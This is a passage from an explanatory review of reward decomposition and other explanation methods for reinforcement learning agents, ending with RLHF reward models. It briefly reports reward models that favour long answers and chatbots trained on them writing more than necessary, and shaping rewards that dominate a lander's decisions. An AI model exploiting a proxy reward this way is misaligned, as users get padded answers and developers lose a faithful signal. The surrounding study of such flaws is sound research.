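The paper presents this as the first proof of its kind. Laroche and colleagues had already proved that the same update leads to the best overall policy if every learner sees the full state. The newer theorem adds the claim about the components, which explanations depend on.

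The theorem has two limits. First, it requires a single optimal policy for the components to describe. If both wards were worth 10, the correct bars for waiting would be 9 and 0 or 0 and 9, depending on how the robot breaks the tie. The second limit is more serious: the theorem covers only Q-values stored in a table. Juozapaitis and colleagues extend drQ to neural networks by giving each head of a DQN the same kind of target, but they prove nothing about the result. For a deep network, the theorem is a good reason to prefer this rule over the others, but it doesn't guarantee that the bars are right.

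### The smallest set of reasons

Bars for every action and every component soon add up to a crowded chart. People usually want to know why the network preferred one action to another, and for that it is enough to subtract. The reward difference explanation (RDX) for preferring $a_1$ to $a_2$ is the list of differences

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

with one number per component. A positive difference is a reason for $a_1$ and a negative one is a reason against it. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from the Atari game Gopher, where a network preferred moving left to moving left while firing. The difference was +0.396 for the reward from gophers and −0.047 for the reward from the ground, so the gopher accounts for the choice.

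With more components, a full RDX becomes hard to read as well. The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) keeps only the differences needed to show why the preferred action comes out ahead. Take a self-driving car that prefers braking to overtaking, with these differences:

| Component | Braking minus overtaking |
|---|---|
| Safety | +6 |
| Lane rules | +3 |
| Comfort | +1 |
| Progress | −6.5 |
| Fuel | −0.5 |

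The reasons against braking add up to the disadvantage, $d = 6.5 + 0.5 = 7$. The positive part of the explanation, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of positive reasons whose sum is greater than $d$. Safety alone gives 6, and safety and comfort together give 7, so neither sum is greater than $d$. Safety and lane rules together give 9, so MSX⁺ is {safety, lane rules}.

A passenger might then ask why safety was not enough by itself. The negative part, MSX⁻, shows why. It is the smallest set of negative reasons that together outweigh the just-insufficient advantage $v$, which is the sum of MSX⁺ without its smallest member, here 9 − 3 = 6. Lost progress, at 6.5, outweighs $v$ by itself, so MSX⁻ is {progress}.

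One sentence can summarize the five numbers: the car braked because safety and lane rules together outweighed the lost progress, though safety alone would not have.

A component missing from an MSX may still matter a good deal, since its absence means only that the argument holds without it. Suppose the difference for safety were 7.1 instead of 6. Safety alone would then outweigh all the disadvantages, and the explanation would omit lane rules, although they would still favour braking by 3 points.

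An MSX can also have both sets empty. This happens by definition when every difference is positive, because the preferred action is then better on every part of the reward. For example, the hospital robot's right turn has differences of +0.09 for deliveries and +3.6 for bumps. An interface would have to explain this in words, since a nurse who saw a blank space would probably conclude that the robot had no reason for turning right.

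An MSX shortens the full list more in some tasks than in others. Erwig and colleagues tested MSXs on a grid where the player has 100 steps to collect fruit while avoiding lightning. There were nine reward types, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. In one position, three fruits gave moving right a total advantage of 0.22 over moving up, which outweighed disadvantages of 0.20. A single fruit gave moving right an advantage of 0.14 over moving left, which outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. One reward type was enough to explain the preference in the vast majority of action pairs.

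These explanations are short partly because they compare only two actions. An earlier kind of minimal explanation, from research on automated planning, had to show that an action beat every alternative. Erwig and colleagues note that this often takes many more reasons, since an action can beat each alternative for a different reason.

### A wall next to the treasure

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the learning rules on Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, monsters, gold bars and treasure. The player loses 10 points for falling off a cliff, and gains 10 for a gold bar and 15 for the better of two treasures. The game ends when the player reaches a cliff, a monster or a treasure. The grid is small enough to calculate the component values exactly, so the researchers could measure how far each rule's learned values were from the correct ones.

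The network versions of drQ and drSARSA both learned the best route, and their component values were almost exactly right. HRA learned neither the best route nor the right values. Its player walked to the cell directly below the treasure and then pushed against the wall until time ran out.

The bars explain this odd behaviour. Going up collects the treasure and ends the game, which leaves no chance of any gold. Pushing against the wall changes nothing, so the treasure head still predicts collecting the treasure one step later, worth 0.99 × 15 = 14.85. The gold head predicts a trip to the gold in the cliffs, and it needs to add only a little over 0.15 for pushing against the wall to score higher than going up. As with the robot with two wards, the total counts two futures that exclude each other.

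The experiment offers limited reassurance about deep networks because the networks in Cliffworld were linear, with one input for each cell of the grid, which makes them equivalent to a table of Q-values. The researchers therefore checked the components against their true values only in a setting very close to the one their theorem covers. The experiment also shows little practical difference between drQ and drSARSA, despite the theoretical case against drSARSA.

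### What steered the lunar lander

Lunar Lander is a larger test, in which a rocket must land gently on a landing pad. At each step the network fires the main engine, the left engine, the right engine or none of them. A safe landing adds 100 points, a crash subtracts 100, and firing an engine subtracts a little for the fuel it uses.

These rewards are hard to learn from, because a beginner crashes almost every time and gets no hint of what would have been better. The game's designers therefore added shaping rewards, which are small, frequent rewards that guide the learner toward a good landing. In Lunar Lander, they depend on the rocket's angle, its speed, its distance from the pad and whether its legs touch the ground. Their purpose is to speed up learning, and keeping the rocket upright, for example, is not a goal in itself.

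Juozapaitis and colleagues split the reward into all eight parts and used drQ and drSARSA to train networks that learned to land reliably. They were surprised to find that the shaping rewards almost entirely governed the decisions. In a typical case near the pad, where avoiding a crash ought to matter most, the explanation for firing the main engine consisted mainly of speed and distance from the pad, and the rewards for landing and crashing contributed little.

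In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern with a different training method and a different measure. Averaged over ten training runs, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence to the end, which they took as a sign of possible overreliance. So the result is probably not specific to one network.

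The bars do not prove that the lander had learned the wrong goal. Shaping rewards are supposed to guide decisions, and van Seijen and colleagues mention a mathematical form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. Also, an RDX shows only differences between actions. If the lander would land safely whether or not it fired the engine at this moment, the landing reward cancels out, however much the network's training depended on it.

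They do show that the headline rewards, like the coin in CoinRun, are a poor guide to what drives the behaviour. A reviewer who read only "100 for landing, −100 for crashing" would have no reason to ask what happens if the shaping rewards ever favour something other than a safe landing.

The bars also exposed two faults. The HRA lander preferred to do nothing and crash because, as its RDX showed, doing nothing avoided the penalties for fuel, speed and tilting. Some of its heads also predicted large positive values for components that can only be penalties, an error that a single total would have hidden. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this error to Adam, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Adam produced small positive errors early in training, and they grew because each prediction feeds into later targets.

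### Networks with a separate actor

The rules so far suit networks that choose from a short list of actions by comparing Q-values. Many robots instead use an actor-critic design, whose actor outputs something like a motor force. MacGlashan and colleagues extend decomposition to these systems in three steps:

1. Give the critic one output per reward component.
2. Train each output with the algorithm's usual rule, using only the reward of its own type.
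3. Add the outputs together again whenever the algorithm uses the critic to improve the actor.

Each component may also have a weight $w_i$, in which case the total is $\sum_i w_i Q_i$. In this method, every output's target uses the next action the actor would take, so the components all describe the same policy, as in drQ for ordinary Q-learning.

They applied the recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, and the plain version did significantly worse than the original, partly because it made the reverse of HRA's mistake. SAC keeps two copies of the critic and uses the lower prediction to guard against overestimates. Taking the lower prediction separately for each component makes the total too low, because the sum of those predictions can't exceed the lower of the two copies' totals. They fixed this by taking every component from whichever copy had the lower total. A further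 correction handles components whose updates to the shared weights conflict. With both changes, the method slightly outperformed SAC over eight simulated control tasks, although its scores varied more.

An RDX is awkward here, because a motor force can take any value and there is no obvious second action to compare with. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a component's influence, which is how much the direction for improving the action changes when that component drops out:

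$$I_i = \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_a Q - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i} \right\rVert$$

In this formula, $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total without component $i$, $\nabla_a$ is the slope with respect to the action, and $\lambda$ is a step size. Because the total is a sum, the subtraction leaves only the slope of $w_i Q_i$. A component whose value is large but barely changes with the action has almost no influence, since the system receives that reward whatever it does. SARFA treats objects similarly and ignores a ghost that lowers the value of every move equally.

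In one example, a simulated two-legged robot had to walk across rough ground, with a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. Early in training, the penalty had far more influence than the reward, and the critic predicted almost no forward movement. The robot had learned to stand still. The researchers restarted training with the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1. This time, the robot made significantly more progress early on.

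The influence of each part of the reward also changed from moment to moment in a trained robot. The reward for moving forward usually had the most influence, but the penalty had more at the edge of a pit and when the robot got stuck.

The tools in this paper are for developers, but two of its warnings also matter to anyone else who reads the bars. First, the components describe only one trained policy. If a hospital asked what would happen if the penalty for bumps were doubled, doubling its weight in the sum would show how the current policy scores under the new priorities, but not how a retrained robot would behave. Second, the bars are less closely tied to behaviour than in a DQN, and the link weakens further if the actor learns from the rewards it actually received, because the critic's predictions then influence its learning less.

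### Parts of the reward in robotics

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, used the bars to explain a simulated robot arm that has to pick coloured cubes from a table in a set order and leave the bowls alone. They chose to explain whole actions, each of the form "pick up whatever is at this spot". With smaller movements, such as the gripper moving a centimetre to the left towards three objects, the bars can't show which object it is heading for. The reward has one part for shape and one for colour. The decomposed system chose correctly 90.93% of the time, compared with 87.64% for ordinary Q-learning, so making the system explainable did not reduce its performance.

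In one scene, the arm chose a blue cube over a red one:

| Spot | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Another spot on a blue cube | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| Red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

Compared with the red cube, the chosen cube scores 0.540 higher on colour and 0.229 lower on shape. Colour decided the choice, which fits the task. Both objects are cubes and earn the same reward for shape, so the difference of 0.229 must come from something else, such as a prediction error or the reward predicted for objects picked up later. A user would be wrong to read the bar labelled "shape" as describing the object's shape.

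The researchers also passed such numbers to ChatGPT so that people could ask questions in ordinary language. Its printed answer about the red cube is sensible, but the prompt contains arithmetic errors. For example, it lists the shape difference between the two blue spots as −0.09 instead of +0.09, which makes the chosen spot look worse on both counts. Nobody asked about that pair in the printed conversation, so the error did no visible harm, but a user would have struggled to notice it in a fluent answer.

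*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues, 2024) also applies the method to several cooperating networks, which adjust virtual-reality traffic over a wireless connection. The original reward combined delay, data rate and the share of data packets that arrive. In the decomposition, the share of packets arriving appeared to contribute most to good performance.

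Much of the recent work in robotics splits the reward for the original purpose of improving learning. *SLAC* (2025) learns a separate Q-value for each reward term on a real robot, and ties each term to the few parts of the action that affect it. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation via Centralized Training* (2026) uses a critic with one head for the task and one for the grasp. It is uncertain how much the splitting itself helps. In *Critic Architecture Matters* (2026), a humanoid robot completed 65.2% of its reaches with two critics and 53.8% with one, but each figure comes from a single run and the two systems differed in several other ways.

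Some of these systems could not produce an RDX. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025) uses a separate critic for each of four groups of rewards, but these critics predict the value of a situation rather than of an action. They could predict low posture rewards for a robot halfway to its feet, but they could not show why it pushed with its left arm instead of its right.

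The driving system in *DriveZero* (2026) also has critics of this kind, in eight channels, but its reward multiplies six scores for driving quality instead of adding them. This way, a car can't make up for a serious failing on one score by doing well on the others. To get separate channels, the designers divide the product among the six scores by a fixed rule based on how far each one falls short. This helps find faults in training, but the size of each channel then depends on the rule as well as on the driving.

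If developers wrote the reward as a single block of code, it first has to be split into parts. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the code as separate components with short names, which users then see as labels. Checking that the components still add up to the original reward would catch an error in the code, but not a misleading name, such as "safety" for a component that mostly measures something else.

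## Can an explanation say when reward will come and what the alternative would have brought?

Reward bars show which kinds of reward a Q-value contains, but not when those rewards are predicted to arrive. The same Q-value can stand for predictions that are very different to a nurse waiting for medicine. A Q-value of 10 could mean 10 points straight away, an even chance of 20 points now or nothing, or, with a discount factor of 0.9, about 29 points ten steps later.

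Two recent methods split the Q-value by time. Other methods start from the question of why a robot didn't do something else, which is what people usually ask when it surprises them.

### One number for each future step

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, call their method Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD). In place of one Q-value per action, the network outputs a list of $N+1$ numbers. The first $N$ are the expected discounted rewards at each of the next $N$ steps, and the last covers everything after that:

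$$q^{\text{TRD}}(s,a) = \Big(E[r_t],\; E[\gamma r_{t+1}],\; \dots,\; E[\gamma^{N-1} r_{t+N-1}],\; E\Big[\sum_{i \ge N} \gamma^i r_{t+i}\Big]\Big)$$

The expectations in the list are calculated under the same policy as the ordinary Q-value, and they add up to that Q-value. The list can't be recovered from the Q-value alone, because many lists have the same total.

In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. The discount factor is 0.95:

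| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down (coins) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up (chest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Both routes bring 4 points in total. The drone goes down because the coins come sooner on that route, which a reader couldn't tell from the values 3.52 and 3.26 alone.

The network learns its lists with a variation on Q-learning. Suppose the hospital robot forecasts four steps ahead, turns right at the junction and receives a reward of 0. At the next spot, the list for the best action is (0, 0, 8.1, 0), with 0 for everything later. These rewards are one step further away from the junction, so each number is discounted, which turns 8.1 into 7.29, and moves along one place. The reward just received goes in front, and the number that falls off the end is added to the "everything later" entry. The target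 for turning right is therefore (0, 0, 0, 7.29), with 0 for everything later.

Training reduces the squared error of each entry separately. Towers and colleagues also tried training on the total alone, but this did not produce the right lists, which makes sense because a list with the 7.29 in the wrong place still has the correct total.

The list for the left turn is (0, 3.6, 0, 0). The nurse could see that the corridor brings reward two steps sooner but only about half as much. To see why, she would need predictions split by component as well as by time, which Towers and colleagues suggest as future work.

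An existing network has to be retrained with a larger output layer before it can produce these lists. The researchers used published DQNs for three Atari games as teachers for new networks. Training ran for five million steps, which took about seven hours on one graphics processor. With lists covering 25 steps, the new networks scored slightly higher than their teachers in all three games. But the forecasts describe only the new network, so if a hospital retrained a network for its explanations and left the old one controlling the robot, the nurse would be reading forecasts for a network that wasn't controlling it.

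In Space Invaders, the forecasts showed a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often the player can shoot. Atari DQNs limit every reward to between −1 and 1, so in games like this one the expected reward at a given step, with the discount removed, is also the probability of scoring at that step. On one screen, the forecast gave high probabilities of scoring 6 and 15 steps ahead, but spread the fourth reward over steps 30 to 40. A user could easily misread the low bars for those later steps as doubt about whether the reward will come, when they may reflect uncertainty only about its timing.

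The lists also help in comparing actions. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the forecasts for firing and doing nothing differed only in that firing brought a reward slightly sooner, so waiting would delay the reward rather than lose it. The two actions' Q-values would show only that firing was a little better.

### Forecasts in plain language

A chart of 40 expected rewards is not much use to most nurses. The doctoral thesis *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) describes the explanations above as suitable for users with a strong understanding of reinforcement learning. For everyone else, it proposes having a large language model summarise the forecast in words. Towers tries three prompts: one gives the model no background, one gives it knowledge of the game, and one gives it knowledge of both the game and the current screen.

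Giving the language model more background probably makes its summary easier to read, but the model may then invent details. The forecast gives the size and timing of a reward but not its source. A language model told that the game is Ms. Pac-Man might attribute a reward to a ghost when the network's prediction was based on pellets. Towers tested the summaries on 100 people in a comparison of four explanation methods.

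### Forecasting events

One way to avoid this guesswork is to forecast named events. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, let the user pick any outcome $o$ that can be measured at each step, and predict its expected value $h$ steps ahead:

$$O_h^{\pi}(s,a) = E\left[\,o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1}) \mid s_0 = s,\; a_0 = a,\; \pi\,\right]$$

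If the outcome is the reward, the discounted sum of these values is the Q-value, as in TRD. If the outcome is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, $O_h^{\pi}$ is the probability of the event at that step.

Temporal Policy Decomposition (TPD) leaves the policy unchanged and trains a separate predictor, called an explainer, for each event. An explainer learns running totals, such as the expected number of pickups within one step, two steps and so on. Subtracting each total from the next gives the forecast for a single step. An explainer can learn from exploratory behaviour, so it can also forecast what would follow actions the policy would not choose.

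The test case is a simulated taxi. It earns 10 points for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping them off, and it loses 1 point per move and 100 for running out of fuel. One move in ten fails because of traffic but still burns fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the explainers predict the pickup at steps 4 to 5 and the drop-off at steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, the taxi refuels first, and the predicted pickup moves to around step 18 or later. A passenger could learn from the two charts that the taxi changes its plan when it has 9 units of fuel instead of 10.

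The charts can also reveal risks. From another position, the policy sends the taxi south. The drop-off will then most likely come at step 7, but the taxi has roughly a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. The policy still chooses south because going east takes longer, requires refuelling and carries a similar expected penalty for running out. A reviewer might ask whether that penalty is high enough, and Ruggeri and colleagues suggest using the forecasts to adjust it.

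The probabilities for different steps don't show which events belong together. With 10 units of fuel, the chart also shows some chance of refuelling, because the taxi changes its plan if it meets traffic early. A reader might think the taxi plans both to refuel and to arrive promptly, when these are alternatives.

Because the world was small, the researchers could calculate the correct forecasts and compare them with the learned ones. The average errors were tiny, but the largest error in a probability was about 0.28 for actions the policy chose and about 0.78 for other actions. The larger error is a problem for anyone asking "why not east?", because the answer depends on the forecast for an action the policy didn't choose. The paper reports no user study.

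### Why not the shorter way?

The main example in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2025) is a robot that goes down around a wall although the way up looks shorter. The upper route passes some stairs, and the robot received penalties there in training. Telling the user that going up has a lower Q-value would be accurate, but the user couldn't use that information.

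Their method trains an extra network, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward $c$. The predictors learn from the robot's experiences during training but never affect its choices. Each one learns values $U_c$ according to

$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = \left|r^c_{t+1}\right| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

The absolute value turns penalties into positive numbers, so $U_c$ measures how strong an influence is and not whether it is good or bad. An explanation then takes four steps:

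1. The user names the action they expected.
2. A simulator plays out the robot's route and the user's route.
3. The program averages each predictor's values along each route.
4. A template turns the differences into a sentence, using descriptions that the developers attached to the rewards.

Suppose the penalty for falling is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The stairs predictor gives a value of 1 next to the stairs, 0.5 two steps away and 0.25 three steps away. If the upper route passes spots with values of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, its average is 0.5. If the lower route stays at least four steps away, its average is at most 0.125. If the goal's influence is similar on both routes, the explanation leaves it out. The resulting sentence begins "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs" and adds that going down "feels safer".

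This gives the user something to act on. Someone who can't retrain the robot can still block off the stairs.

The wording implies more than the calculation supports. The equation always assumes that the next action will be the one with the most influence, as HRA does, so the stairs predictor measures how soon the robot could reach the stairs if it headed straight for them. $U_c$ doesn't measure fear or the predicted chance of a fall, and a robot that always passes the stairs safely would get the same value as a clumsy one. The sentence means only that the upper route goes close to some stairs.

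The predictors also don't always match the policy. In a small grid world, Alabdulkarim and colleagues scored each action by subtracting its negative influences from its positive ones. The highest-scoring action matched the policy's choice 72% of the time, rising to 83% where at least one influence was fairly strong. The method also needs access to the robot's training and a good simulator, which would be much harder to build for a corridor full of patients than for a grid.

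The first user study had 81 participants. They watched a character cross a grid of coloured shapes, some of them dangerous, and predicted whether it would go up or down. The researchers rigged the first round so that everyone guessed wrong, and then scored the next two:

| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential Explanation | 85.7% |
| Average Q-value of each route | 66.7% |
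| Heat map of the network's values | 63.2% |
| None | 55.0% |

Only the difference between Experiential Explanations and no explanation was significant. The experiential sentences named the dangerous shape, so participants could look for it in the next round. They could not identify the shape from a pair of averages such as 9.84 and 9.66.

The second study tested 96 people on Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 influence predictors. The researchers disguised the objects, for example by drawing zombies as ducks, so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about games. Correct predictions rose from 41% before the explanation to 72% afterwards. They stayed at 28% for people who saw the network's values, and fell from 38% to 34% for people who saw no explanation.

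The experiential group also did better at ranking what influenced the character. However, that task used the same scenario the explanation had just described, so it partly tested memory. Some people who did well still felt they lacked an explanation. One answered every question correctly but said they did not know the character's goal.

These results are a good reason to name the sources of reward, but not necessarily to use influence predictors, because neither study included reward bars, which also name the sources.

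### A chance of success

A robot could also give a much shorter answer, such as "moving right has an 89.7% chance of reaching the table". Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, compared answers like this with technical ones, such as "moving right has a Q-value of 0.621". They describe three ways to obtain the probability:

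- **From memory:** the robot records every move and divides the number of moves in successful sequences by the total.
- **By learning:** the robot learns a second value for each action, with an update like that of Q-learning but without discounting. Its only signal is whether the task succeeded.
- **From the Q-value:** a formula converts the Q-value directly, where $R^T$ is the total reward for finishing the task:

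$$\hat{P}_s \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R^T} + 1$$

The result is capped between 0 and 1. For a Q-value of 0.621 and a final reward of 1, the formula gives 0.897, the figure in the example.

Converting the Q-value into a probability of delivery needs no extra memory or training, but it makes a delayed reward look like a risky one. At the hospital junction, the left turn has a Q-value of 3.6 and the delivery is worth 10, so the formula gives 78%, close to the true 80%. The right turn gets 93%, although its delivery is certain. A certain delivery on the twenty-first step would get only 54%, because discounting shrinks its Q-value. The learned version would avoid this problem because it doesn't discount.

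Even a correct probability of success doesn't show what happens when the attempt fails. An 80% chance of delivering the medicine sounds acceptable to a nurse who doesn't know that the other 20% involves hitting someone.

The study recruited 228 people online and analysed the responses of the 183 who took at least five minutes. Participants saw four robot scenarios, including videos of a real robot, and rated eight explanations from 0 (not at all useful) to 10 (extremely useful). The program chose at random whether each explanation used a Q-value or a probability.

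The 84 people who knew least about machine learning rated the Q-values 1.94 on average and the probabilities 7.56. The 22 self-rated experts gave the two 7.33 and 8.36. Non-experts also slightly preferred answers that compared two actions to answers about a single action (7.88 against 7.25 for probabilities).

The statistical tests compared each set of ratings with the middle of the scale, not with each other, but the gap among non-experts is too large for this to matter much. A bigger limitation is that participants only gave ratings and didn't have to predict anything, so the study shows what people find useful, not what they understood. A bare Q-value is also a very weak baseline, because a number like 0.621 means little to someone who doesn't know the scale.

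### Watching both outcomes

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method designed for laypeople that shows the alternative instead of describing it. It was tested on a simulated car on a motorway. At a chosen moment, the simulator makes the car take its second-best action, and the policy then controls the car for seven more steps. The viewer sees a video of the real car in green, with a red rectangle showing where the car would have gone.

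To find moments worth showing, the program compares the values of the two final situations:

$$\text{importance} = \left|V(s^{\text{chosen}}_{\text{end}}) - V(s^{\text{alternative}}_{\text{end}})\right|$$

Here $V$ is the total future reward the network expects from a situation. The researchers trained three cars, each with its own weights on changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants watched four moments for each car and judged which of two goals it cared about more. Some saw reward bars instead of the comparison videos, and some saw both:

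| Explanation | Study 1 (115 people) | Study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips only | 31% | – |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

Combining the videos and the bars was significantly better than using either alone in both studies. In study 2, each person saw all three kinds of explanation, with the combination always last, so practice could have helped. Practice can't explain the result of study 1, because each person saw only one kind. The combination probably worked better because the bars show the car's priorities and the videos show how those priorities affect its driving.

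The scores for the separate explanations are less impressive. Amitai and colleagues describe them as better than random, but guessing would have scored 50% if people were choosing between two goals.

The method works badly when changing one action has little effect. The researchers also tried selecting moments by the gap between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, but the car tended to return to its original path, so the two videos looked almost the same. They suggest forcing a sequence of different actions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the method only works with a limited list of actions, which rules out robots that output a motor force. The second-best action also may not be the one the viewer is asking about, although the program could let the viewer choose.

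A video also shows only one possible future. If the hospital robot's simulator played out the left turn, four videos out of five would end in a quick delivery. A nurse who saw one of these would conclude that the robot was wrong to take the long way. She would see her mistake from the reward bars, because they include the possible bump that was absent from her video.

People did not enjoy getting both, however. In study 2, 28 of the 49 participants ranked the videos first and 26 ranked the combination last, even though the group had answered more questions correctly with the combination. One participant called it "too confusing".

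## What if the reward was itself learned from people, as in chatbots?

An engineer can tell a nurse why the hospital robot earns 10 points for a delivery, because a person chose that number. But most people now encounter deep reinforcement learning in chatbots, and a good answer is much harder to define than a delivery. Developers therefore often train a second neural network, called a reward model, to supply the reward. It takes a question and an answer and outputs a score.

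Explaining the chatbot through its reward then means explaining another neural network first. Some methods for doing this could help a layperson much more than others.

### From pairs of answers to a score

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. People see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit those choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Researchers call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

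The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the scores to the choices. If $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer $A$ to question $x$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Suppose a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. Answer A explains the risk and suggests asking a pharmacist, and answer B just says yes. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the formula converts the gap of 1.5 into an 82% chance that a person would choose A. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability of the answer the person actually chose. If the person chose A, this value is only 0.20 and the weights barely change, but if they chose B, it is 1.70 and the weights change more, in the direction that narrows the gap.

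The 82% depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same result. A single score therefore means nothing without others to compare it with. When Christian and colleagues gave ten public reward models the same one-word answers, the average score was −30.4 in one model and +16.6 in another.

In the last stage, the chatbot's policy $\pi$ changes to earn a higher score without moving too far from $\pi_0$, the version that existed before. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, write this goal as

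$$\max_{\pi}\; E[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $y$ is the chatbot's answer, $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two versions differ, and $\beta$ sets the price of differing.

This procedure records which answer a person chose but not why, so the reward model can use any feature that tends to separate chosen answers from rejected ones. The best-known example is length. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that some reward models favour long answers whatever their quality, and that chatbots trained with them write more than necessary.

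The reward model is normally used only during training. Like the critic in an actor-critic system, it does not choose the chatbot's words, so explaining its score describes only what training encouraged. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons of answers, which leaves no separate score to inspect.

### The instructions behind the choices

The people who compare answers follow guidelines as well as their own taste. Developers write these guidelines to turn aims such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty into instructions, as Christian and colleagues note. A language model can also make the comparisons instead of a person, as Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of where rewards come from.

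Some developers publish guidelines of this kind, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, and these can indirectly shape the reward. In 2022 Anthropic described a method in which a language model judges which of two answers better fits a written principle, and those judgements train the reward model. In 2024 OpenAI said it intended to use its Model Spec to guide the people who compare answers.

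Guidelines are also the easiest part of this process for a layperson to read. A patient could look up whether a chatbot is supposed to refuse questions about drug doses. But a guideline has the same weakness as the published rule "1 for the coin" in CoinRun, and there are more steps between the document and the behaviour. Someone interprets the text, a reward model generalises from that person's choices, and the chatbot learns from the reward model. The patient also can't learn from the text how many points of helpfulness the reward model would trade for a little more caution.

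### Scores with names

Wang and colleagues built a reward model, ArmoRM, that produces named ratings before it produces a total. It works in three steps:

1. One layer predicts 19 ratings for the answer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It learns them from datasets in which each answer has separate marks for separate qualities, for example from 1 to 5.
2. A small network called the gate looks only at the question and gives each rating a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.
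3. The total is the weighted sum of the ratings.

The separate marks contain information that a plain comparison leaves out. A comparison records only which answer won, so a 5 to 1 win looks the same as a 3 to 2 win.

The gate matters as much as the ratings. Suppose ArmoRM had only three ratings and had to score two answers to a question about sleeping pills:

| Answer | Safety | Correctness | Helpfulness | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 |
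|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Direct | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Whether the cautious or the direct answer wins depends on whether the gate treats the question as dangerous or routine. A reader needs to see the weights to understand the result, but nothing explains the weights themselves, because the gate is another neural network trained on comparisons.

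This method is the closest to reward bars, and a layperson could read it in much the same way, though its ratings judge an existing answer rather than predict future reward as reward bars do. Wang and colleagues imagine a score that turns out to be 40% helpfulness and 60% length, a problem anyone could see.

The ratings' names can be misleading, though, because most of the 19 ratings were strongly correlated with verbosity. A rating labelled "helpfulness" was therefore partly measuring length. ArmoRM corrects for this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others, with the multiple chosen so that the correlation disappears on a reference dataset. Some of the correlation could return on other kinds of text.

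Adding the names did not make the scores worse. RewardBench, a standard test, checks how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. ArmoRM got 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built from. Most of the gain came from reasoning and difficult chat questions, while its result on ordinary chat fell slightly, from 99.4 to 96.9. These figures measure only the total score, so a reward model could do well on them even if it rated honesty poorly.

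### Every possible one-word answer

Christian and colleagues looked more directly at which answers score well. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. A token is a word or a fragment of text, and the vocabularies contained about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. This produced a complete ranking of tokens from best to worst for each model.

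Two models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. One ranked "LOVE" first, with "wonder" and "hope" not far below. The other ranked "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The first model gave its lowest scores mostly to words for violence, along with slurs, and the second mostly to scraps of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups.

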